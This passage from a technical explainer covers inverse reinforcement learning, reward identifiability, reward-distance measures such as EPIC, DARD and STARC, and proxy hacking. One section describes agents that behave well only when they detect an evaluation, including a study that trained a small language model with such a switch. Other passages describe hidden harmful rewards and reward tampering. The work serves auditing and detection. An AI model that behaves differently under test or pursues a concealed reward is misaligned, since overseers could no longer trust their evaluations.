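The 2025 paper proves that this ambiguity is general. The result applies to noisy versions of all three agents in nearly any environment where every run ends within a fixed number of steps. For every reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the two discount functions are equal at the first step. The proof also covers an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything later, which may be the more relevant case for software.

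### Same route, different rewards

Two agents can behave alike even when one of them has a harmful reward, and this is the case that worries a tester. Suppose the first robot has the intended reward, and the second has the same reward plus 5 points, once per run, for carrying its camera past the open files in the accounts office. The lobby route passes that office on its second step.

For the second robot, the lobby route is worth 6.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.7 instead of 6.2, and the loading-bay route is still worth 3.1. If both robots always take the best route, both always go through the lobby, and an observer could not tell them apart even after watching a thousand deliveries.

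Now builders open a door that lets either robot deliver on the second step without passing the accounts office. This route is worth −1 + 9 = 8 to either robot. The first robot switches to it, and the second keeps going past the files. The door changes the transitions but neither robot's reward function.

If the two robots had chosen more randomly, their behaviour would have differed before the builders came. At temperature 10, the first would take the lobby 58% of the time and the second 68%. A tester who knew the temperature and the intended reward could notice that the second robot took the lobby more often than expected.

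The new door exposed the second robot because it happened to separate the delivery from the files. Other harmful rewards need other changes to expose them. A robot that would earn 1,000 points for getting into a locked server room behaves as intended as long as the lock holds. If the lock starts to fail one time in a hundred, trying the handle earns about 10 points on average, as much as a delivery.

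Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the transition probabilities change even slightly, the same behaviour in the old environment could come from two rewards that are as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. These worst-case results do not make a hidden reward likely, but they mean that good behaviour in one environment cannot rule out a hidden reward that matters in a slightly different one.

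### Watching the agent in several environments

The obvious remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much ambiguity this can remove. Some always remains, because behaviour does not reveal the reward's scale or any constant added to it, and because any behaviour is optimal for an agent whose rewards are all zero. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational and consider it harmless. The rest, which they call experimental, comes from different rewards that happen to agree in the environments tried so far.

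Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could be because only x has value, or a square y on the way could have value too. After the experimenter moves some walls, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The experimenter now knows that y has value, and roughly how much compared with x.

If she can arrange any transitions she likes, a short procedure finds the reward of every state:

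1. She groups the states into pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent settles in whichever it values more. Each such experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst.
2. In every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that sends the agent permanently to the best state or the worst. She adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

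The second step is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, with states in place of holidays. It works on all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 21 experiments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 1%.

In practice, nobody can rebuild an office that freely. When an experimenter has a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh recommend choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, and they prove that this strategy is close to the best possible. Choosing environments is worth the effort. In simulated mazes with 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points and five were worth 1 point each, the best method restricted to a single maze still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 points.

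Their results require an agent that behaves optimally in every environment and a reward that depends only on the state. The reward must also stay the same when the environment changes.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, needed only two environments, because they studied maximum-causal-entropy agents. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the entropy weight α, and that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Rearranging the formula for the agent's policy then gives

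$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(S')\right]$$

where V(s) is the value of being in state s. The observer can see π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that she may put in any function V she likes and will always get exactly one reward that explains the policy. With n states, this leaves n numbers undetermined. Moving from one V to another is a form of shaping.

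An agent may prefer an action for its immediate reward or for the later reward it leads to, and the policy reflects only their combined effect. Observing the agent at a second discount factor can separate them. Suppose a robot with entropy weight 1 turns left or right at the entrance, then takes one more step without a choice before the run ends. Let x be the advantage of left in immediate reward and y its advantage in the reward one step later. The logarithm of the odds of turning left is then x + γy, where γ is the discount factor. If the tester measures 1.4 when γ is 0.9, many pairs of x and y fit. If she also measures 1.0 when γ is 0.5, subtracting gives 0.4y = 0.4, so y is 1 and x is 0.5.

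In general, behaviour in two environments or under two discount factors identifies the reward up to a constant if the pair is what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping, where it means that only trivial potentials are consistent with the behaviour in both. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns, so environments where actions have sufficiently different effects usually meet the condition.

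In practice, if the environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the measured action probabilities become large errors in the inferred reward. The observer also has to see the agent act in every state, so she learns nothing about the server room while it stays locked.

A single environment can be enough to identify the reward if every run has a fixed length. With one step left, the agent's choice depends only on the reward for that step, while earlier choices also depend on where the step leads. An observer can therefore learn from the approaching end of a run much as they would from a change in discount factor. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives exact conditions for identifying the reward of maximum-entropy agents in deterministic environments with one starting state and rewards that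 do not change over time.

In that setting, the probability of each whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so an observer can work out the totals, up to an added constant, from how often each path occurs. The observer can split these totals into rewards for single steps only if the paths differ enough. If a robot can only alternate between rooms A and B, every run of a given length contains the same number of steps from each. Raising all the rewards in A by the same amount then raises every total equally, so the observer cannot detect the change.

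If every step can eventually lead to every other, the condition is that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop, and runs must also be long enough. An option to stand still is a loop of length 1, so it satisfies the condition on loops. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay put.

The result can fail when the environment is random. If the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, an agent that gets a 10-point bonus in one state acts exactly like an agent that doesn't. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to environments with some randomness, provided that different sequences of actions lead the agent to spend its time in different enough states.

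### Reward or irrationality

All these methods rely on an assumption about how well the agent pursues its reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without that assumption. They write about human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy p(R). The observer sees only the policy.

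A robot that reliably brings parcels to the right doors may value deliveries and plan well, or it may value parcels going astray and always pick the worst action for that goal. If p(R) is the behaviour that planner p produces for reward R, and −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the two explanations predict the same behaviour. They agree in every environment, so moving walls cannot distinguish them. More generally, any reward fits any policy if the observer may choose the planner freely.

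The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, though it may seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs.

Some of the simplest explanations of an agent's behaviour are absurd. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed policy. Another combines a reward of 1 point for taking the same action as the observed policy with a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. Any program that produces a correct explanation can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into one of these absurd pairs, so they are never much more complex than the correct explanation. The proof assumes a programming language in which such basic operations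 are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a human's behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker for a machine whose planner is a short, known algorithm, but the argument from the minus signs is just as strong.

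The same ambiguity affects an invariance test, because either a hidden source of reward or a planner that handles large numbers badly could explain all of the robot's behaviour.

Researchers usually respond by adding assumptions about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are plausible. People must share some of them, because they often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that assumes particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infers these together with the preferences. Another approach starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. According to Skalse and Abate, a study that learned the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

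A tester can infer which policies are optimal from the fairly weak assumption that the robot takes the best actions in each state more often than the others and takes every action sometimes. If this holds, even a method that wrongly assumes the robot is Boltzmann-rational will look for a reward whose best actions are the ones the robot favours. Those are the truly best actions, so the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, although it may rank the remaining policies wrongly. Skalse and Abate build a general theory of such robustness to wrong assumptions about behaviour. The weak assumption also excludes the robot that wants parcels to go astray and plans backwards. An engineer who wrote the planning code has good grounds for this assumption, but for a trained network she has to argue for it from how the training worked.

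### Agents that can recognise the evaluation

Even a correct model of the planner is not enough if the agent behaves differently when it is under test, as some language models do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses this case formally. He compares hypotheses about an agent, each of which specifies how it would act in any situation, given whatever signs of an evaluation it can observe. The theorem has three assumptions:

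- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible agents include some whose actions depend on signals that are correlated with the evaluation.
- Two of the possible agents act identically throughout the evaluated interactions and differently elsewhere.

So no test confined to those interactions can distinguish these two agents, however often the evaluator repeats it. This is because the probability of any record of the evaluation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the agent's responses, which are the same for both agents.

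The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. The theorem does not show that such pairs are common or that ordinary training produces them. The second assumption makes it easy for a pair to arise, because an agent that can detect a test needs only one extra rule to behave well during it. More tests that the agent can detect by the same signal will not expose it.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. Every evaluation layout had blue guardrails, but only half the deployment layouts did. One agent always avoided the lava, while another took a risky shortcut whenever guardrails were scarce. In 100,000 evaluation runs, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, those rates rose to 0.024% and 48%. A few evaluation layouts without guardrails would have exposed the second agent's behaviour.

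He also built an example by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a refusal label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a compliance label when they announced deployment. With the exact wording from training, it gave the right label every time on new prompts. With paraphrased instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in two thirds. The experiment shows that someone can build such a switch with modest resources, but not that models develop one by themselves. It also suggests that rewording the signs of a test can disrupt a switch tied to particular words.

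Hiding the evaluation is one way to limit the problem. Let C record whether the agent is in evaluation or deployment, each equally likely, and let Z be everything the agent observes. The mutual information I(Z; C) measures how much Z reveals about C. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Z;C)}$$

If an agent's observations contain no information about which of two rewards applies, it must behave the same way on average under both. If they contain 0.02 nats of information, the probability of any action can differ by at most 0.2 between the two. An invariance test can itself give the agent a clue, because an agent that never encounters tenfold rewards in ordinary work may treat them as a sign of a test.

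The other remedy is to look beyond inputs and outputs to a model's internal representations, which may differ between two agents that behave identically. Santos-Grueiro recommends such evidence but notes that nobody has yet established which internal features correspond to robust alignment and which to a habit that appears only during tests.

### Auditing language models by inferring their rewards

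Researchers have begun to apply IRL to language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) audited a model they had trained to write less toxic text. They knew the true reward because it came from a program that scores toxicity. They treated each response as a single action and assumed its reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text.

For each prompt, they paired a response from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's response as preferred. The probability of this preference depends on the difference between the two rewards. They estimated a probability distribution over the weights from many such pairs. A wide distribution means that many different rewards fit the data, which a single best estimate would not show.

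Bou and colleagues add the data in rounds and treat a narrowing distribution over rewards as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, with the bell-shaped distributions and preference formula they use, an exact fit narrows with each round of data even if the comparisons contradict one another. The distribution also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features.

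Their other checks are more informative. They look for prompts on which the plausible rewards disagree, because the inferred reward is least reliable there. They also insert irrelevant keywords, which should make a sound estimate less certain but make an estimate that relies on a shortcut overconfident. Finally, they train the original model on the average inferred reward and find that toxicity falls by about as much as in a model trained on the true reward. This confirms that the inferred reward is good enough to reproduce the behaviour on prompts of this kind, but a reward that differs from it only on untested prompts would reproduce that behaviour equally well.

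Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on the most informative pairs, those that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method recovered the reward of a detoxified model better than earlier IRL methods did. It resembles Amin and Singh's choice of mazes, but it selects from existing responses instead of creating new situations. An auditor who suspected a particular harmful reward would still have to write prompts on which that reward and the intended one favour different answers.

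## Measuring the distance between a proxy and the intended reward

An engineer who has both the proxy reward and the intended reward as computer programs can compare them directly, without an agent. She first has to remove differences that don't change the best behaviour, such as those made by shaping a reward or multiplying it by ten, because subtracting one reward from the other would count them too. She can then measure the difference that remains.

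The usual alternative is to train an agent on the proxy and measure how much intended reward it earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this makes a good proxy look bad if the training fails, and can make a bad proxy look good if its errors don't affect behaviour during the test. For example, suppose a user likes place A best, then B, then C, and the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C instead of B. They therefore designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that can be computed without training an agent.

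### How EPIC works

The first step is canonicalisation, which turns a reward function into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. Let m(x) be the average reward for a step that leaves state x, where the engineer draws the action and the next state independently from fixed distributions, for example uniform ones. Let m̄ be the average of m(x) over states from the same distribution. The canonical reward for a step from s to s′ is

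$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for the step. It also changes the average reward for leaving s by −Φ(s) plus a constant, so subtracting that average cancels the −Φ(s) in the step's reward. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels the γΦ(s′). The last term, an average over all steps, cancels the remaining constants.

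The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the distance D. D is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The engineer calculates the correlation over a coverage distribution of her choice, which sets how much each step counts. For example, she might use the steps a robot takes when it moves at random.

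### A copy and a proxy in two rooms

The example of an agent circling between two rooms for bonuses is small enough to work through by hand. The discount factor is 0.9, and the intended reward pays 4 points for moving from room A to the goal and nothing for any other move. Once the agent reaches the goal, it stays there forever and earns nothing more.

One alternative is a disguised copy, which multiplies the intended reward by ten and adds shaping with a potential of 10 in room B and 0 elsewhere. The other is the faulty proxy, which adds a plain bonus of 1 point for each step from A to B. The three places give nine pairs of start and finish, and EPIC with uniform coverage counts all nine equally, including those where no agent can get from the start to the finish in one step.

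| Step | Intended | Copy | Proxy | Intended, canonical | Copy, canonical | Proxy, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 | −5.33 | −0.67 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 1 | −1.73 | −17.33 | −1.17 |
| A to goal | 4 | 40 | 4 | 2.27 | 22.67 | 1.83 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| B to B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.40 | −4.00 | −0.50 |
| B to goal | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.40 | −4.00 | −0.50 |
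| Goal to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| Goal to B | 0 | 9 | 0 | −0.40 | −4.00 | −0.50 |
| Goal to goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −4.00 | −0.50 |

Under the intended reward, the step from A to the goal earns 4. The average reward is 4/3 for steps leaving A, 0 for steps leaving the goal and 4/9 over all nine steps, so the step's canonical value is 4 + 0 − 1.33 − 0.9 × 0.44 = 2.27.

The copy's canonical values are exactly ten times those of the intended reward, so its distance is 0. The proxy's correlation with the intended reward is 0.972, which gives a distance of 0.12.

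That is a low figure for a proxy whose best policy never reaches the goal. An agent in these rooms can vary only how often it leaves when it is in A. Leaving more often always raises the intended return and lowers the proxy return, so the two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite order. The EPIC distance is small because seven of the nine steps do not affect that choice, and because leaving still gives more immediate reward than moving to B.

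### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough EPIC distance does limit the damage. Regret here means the return, measured by reward R₁, that an agent loses by following the best policy for R₂:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

The norm ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the reward function. K corrects for thin coverage. For example, K must be at least 9 if one of the two best policies is certain to take a particular step at some moment and that step makes up a ninth of the coverage distribution. The regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, in any environment that has the same states, actions and discount factor and that the coverage distribution fits.

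In the two rooms, the bound allows a loss of more than 200 points, although the agent can lose at most 4. The bound is useful when the distance is extremely small, but at a distance of 0.12 it doesn't rule out any loss the agent could suffer.

### The maze experiment

In practice, the distance predicted training results much better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by several methods, measured each one's EPIC distance from the true reward, and trained agents on each. They also trained agents in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The table gives the distance under three coverage distributions, followed by the trained agents' true return.

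| Reward function | Random moves | Expert moves | Mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned by regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
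| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, agents trained on the two rewards with small distances did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had distances several times larger, and agents trained on them did poorly.

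Mirage is the most relevant row for detecting proxy exploitation. Gleave and colleagues designed it to have a small distance from the true reward despite being a bad proxy. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it pays more than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot, and expert moves reach it even less often. Mirage therefore has a smaller distance than any learned reward under either coverage distribution, even though an agent trained on it performs terribly. Mixing expert and random moves raised the distance enough to reveal the problem, because the expert moves get round the wall and the random ones then stray from the path.

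A simpler method, correlating the total returns of recorded runs under the two rewards, can give a nonzero distance between equivalent rewards. This is because shaping shifts each run's return by the potential of its starting state, and starting states vary. Gleave and colleagues measured a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards using this method.

### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC also counts steps that are impossible in the environment. Suppose another reward function matches the intended one except that it gives 4 points for going straight from room B to the goal, through a wall. No agent can collect those points, so behaviour stays the same, yet the EPIC distance is 0.49, four times that of the proxy that makes the agent circle.

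There is a case for counting such steps. If builders put a door in the wall, the extra 4 points become real, and an engineer would want to know about them beforehand. The trouble is that a learned reward function has never seen an impossible step and may return any number at all for it. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps EPIC's second step but draws the states for canonicalisation from a model of the environment:

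$$C_{\text{DARD}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mu(s') - \mu(s) - \gamma\,\nu(s,s')$$

Here μ(x) is the average reward over the transitions possible from x, and ν(s, s′) is the average reward for going from a state that can follow s to a state that can follow s′.

Wulfe and colleagues tested the EPIC and DARD distances on an agent that has to reach a target while avoiding bouncing balls. A reward that was correct on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones had an EPIC distance of 0.64 and a DARD distance of 0, and agents trained on it did well. On a simulated robot arm, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned by regression (0.182), but agents trained on the preference reward earned 33 points and those trained on the regression reward earned 82. The DARD distance was smaller for the regression reward,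 which matches the agents' scores.

They also found that DARD does badly where neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. The engineer has to assume that the environment will not change much.

DARD does not completely remove the influence of impossible steps. Its last term pairs a state that follows s with a state that follows s′, and the agent may have no way to get from one to the other. In the two rooms, the unreachable 4 points therefore still produce a distance of 0.26 if every possible step counts equally. DARD fails more seriously on the faulty proxy, giving it a distance of exactly 0. Circling earns more under the proxy only because the agent can repeat it, but DARD's averages cover only the next step or two, over which leaving for the goal looks better under both rewards.

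### Bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from the result that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by scaling, shaping and redistribution over next states. EPIC and DARD remove the first two differences but not redistribution. A STARC distance (for Standardised Reward Comparison) removes all three. One way to do so uses the value V of each state under some fixed policy:

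$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right]$$

This is the advantage of action a when the agent follows the fixed policy afterwards, so it takes the whole future into account. The average includes only next states that can occur. The engineer then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two rewards.

Suppose the fixed policy in the two-room example chooses between leaving and moving to B with equal probability in A. Under the intended reward, leaving has an advantage of 0.64 and moving to B has −0.64. Under the faulty proxy, leaving has −0.20 and moving to B has 0.20. All other advantages are zero because there is no choice anywhere else. After division by size, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so the distance between the rewards is the largest possible.

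| Compared with the intended reward | Effect on the best policy | EPIC | DARD | STARC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy, multiplied by ten | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy with the plain bonus | Circles forever | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 extra points for an impossible step | None | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0 |

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if a small value guarantees a small loss. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the two rewards. There must be a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

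$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

The bracket is the gap between the best and the worst possible return, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. Conversely, a distance is complete if a large value guarantees a large loss for some pair of policies. All STARC distances are sound and complete. Any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors, so there is little room for a better one in a fixed environment.

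No distance that standardises only scaling and shaping, as EPIC does, is sound. Following the exact opposite of a reward is the worst thing an agent can do under that reward. Adding the same huge reward for an impossible step to both functions changes neither the agent's behaviour nor the loss. But the shared part dominates both functions, so their correlation approaches 1 and the distance between them approaches 0. In the two-room example, adding 100 points for the impossible step from B to the goal reduces the EPIC distance between the intended reward and its opposite from 1 to 0.04.

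This does not contradict the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, which includes the overall size of the reward function. The useless 100 points increase that size, but the stakes for the agent remain 4 points.

Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built in the same way. The improvement is moderate, and random rewards are an easy test because nobody designed them to mislead.

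In larger environments, engineers have to estimate STARC distances from samples, and noise pushes the estimates up. On a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but an engineer who saw only the 0.90 would conclude that the shaped copy was a poor proxy.

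### When most steps are missing from the data

All these calculations become unreliable when the engineer has rewards for only a few steps. A grid of 100 squares has 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those steps. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how missing steps affect EPIC. They took a reward function that gave 1 for each step, shaped it in 1,000 random ways and canonicalised the same step each time, which should always give the same number. With complete data it did. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

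Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages over states that actually follow one another in the data:

$$\begin{aligned}C_{\text{SRRD}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma\,M(s',S_1) - M(s,S_2) - \gamma\,M(S_3,S_4)\\ &+ \gamma^2\left[M(S_1,S_5) - M(S_4,S_5)\right]\\ &+ \gamma\left[M(S_3,S_6) - M(S_2,S_6)\right]\end{aligned}$$

M(X, Y) is the average reward for steps from states in X to states in Y. S₁ is the set of states that follow s′, and S₂ is the set of states that follow s and do not end the run. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded steps, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ contains those that follow S₂. The first line resembles EPIC, but its four groups of states can differ, so some of the shaping would remain. The other four terms cancel it.

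Steps from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅ may still be missing from the data. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the remaining shaping error, relative to the size of the canonical rewards, is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. They assume the data include nearly all the steps that follow the environment's normal course.

The main simulations compared rewards with shaped copies of themselves, so the correct distance was always 0, and SRRD came closest to it. This shows that SRRD seldom reports a difference that isn't there, but not that it detects a dangerous one. A second experiment tested how well each distance picks up real differences, by using it to work out which agent an inferred or hand-written reward belonged to. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24, though often by only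 a few percentage points.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A proxy can be hackable even when it is very close to the intended reward, as Skalse and colleagues showed in the 2022 paper that defined hackable pairs. They call a reward function trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to it. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they are equivalent on it.

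The proof again treats a policy's expected return as a linear function of its discounted step counts. The policies with the same intended return as a given policy therefore lie on a flat surface through it, and those with the same proxy return lie on another. If the two surfaces cross at an angle, the intended return falls and the proxy return rises in a wedge between them. An open set contains policies in every direction, including some in the wedge, and any one of those makes the pair of rewards hackable. For the pair to be unhackable, the surfaces must coincide and both returns must rise on the same side, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid this result, because they too include an open set.

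When the set of policies is finite, a proxy can differ from the intended reward without being hackable, because the two rewards may disagree only about how to rank policies outside the set. One can find such a proxy by gradually turning the intended reward into its opposite and stopping as soon as two policies that used to differ in reward are tied. The resulting reward function ties policies that the intended reward distinguishes, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

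*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem on finite sets, which is that the policies' counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The counts in the two rooms lie on one line, which is why the faulty proxy reversed the whole ranking.

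An unhackable proxy can become hackable when the robot has more policies to choose from. The household robot's proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, but not if it can also choose at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the household and 0.5 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, is worth 0.6 under both. The second policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though it is worth less to the household.

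Even without randomness, whether a proxy can be hacked depends on the exact reward values. A proxy that gives three rooms equal value is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the last room is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the first two above cleaning the last one alone.

Most trained agents, including language models, choose actions with probabilities that training can adjust continuously, so the relevant theorem is the one for open sets. A STARC distance is zero only for equivalent rewards. Any non-trivial proxy at a positive distance from the intended reward is therefore hackable, however small the distance.

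A small STARC distance can cap the loss. The cap holds for every pair of policies, so stronger optimisation cannot push the loss above it while the environment stays the same. The size of the cap depends on the constant U, which can be large. If U were 50, a distance of 0.01 would still allow an agent to lose half the difference in expected reward between the best and worst policies.

Skalse and colleagues concluded in 2022 that learned rewards are perhaps better used as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. They added that their definition of hackability is strict, because a proxy is hackable if it reverses the intended reward's ranking of just one pair of policies, even if training would never move from one policy to the other.

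### Finding an intended reward to compare with

Computing any of these distances requires a program that calculates the intended reward, or a trusted stand-in for it, at any step. For the delivery robot, that program would have to determine whether a parcel reached the person who ordered it. An engineer who had such a program, and found that it takes little compute to run, would train the robot on it instead of a proxy. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

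They suggest two substitutes for the intended reward. If the intended reward is hard but not impossible to evaluate, the engineer can evaluate it a limited number of times, for example by telephoning recipients, and fit a stand-in to the results. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is 0.05 from the stand-in and the stand-in is within 0.02 of the intended reward, the proxy is at most 0.07 from the intended reward. She still needs evidence for the 0.02 figure. The other suggestion is to learn many reward functions by different methods and trust the largest cluster, which is weaker evidence because methods that learn from the same data can make the same mistake.

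Even a perfect comparison of the written reward functions cannot show whether a trained agent has come to pursue something else. Inferring the agent's own reward first would bring back the ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning.

Recent applications are mostly in simulated robotics, where the benchmark supplies the true reward. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise its EPIC distance from the true reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to score vision-language models that judge a robot's progress from images, and finds that fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

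*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines four methods that revise a reward function over several rounds. The revisions did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own, and the EPIC distance did not predict how well the trained agents scored (the rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). The coverage distribution came only from competent policies, which may explain the lack of correlation, since the same kind of narrow coverage hid Mirage. Rewards quite unlike the benchmark's may also teach the same task equally well.

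These distances are still largely a proposal for language models. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC among the ways to evaluate reward models, while Nyanhongo and colleagues leave language-model rewards to future work. The canonical form would be simple for a reward model that scores whole responses. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt has no effect on the trained model, so the engineer could subtract each reward's average score for each prompt and correlate the remaining scores from the two rewards.

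Ignoring scale would be a mistake here, however. With a fixed KL penalty, multiplying a reward model's scores by ten changes the language model it trains, yet the distance would still be 0. The engineer would also need responses like those the language model will produce after training, since a flaw that today's responses never trigger would be as invisible as Mirage.

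## Detecting reward tampering by rescaling

Even a perfect reward function is useless if the agent can interfere with how the reward is computed or delivered. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. Reward function tampering changes the reward function itself or the feedback that trains it, while input tampering gives the reward function false information.

### Rocks and diamonds

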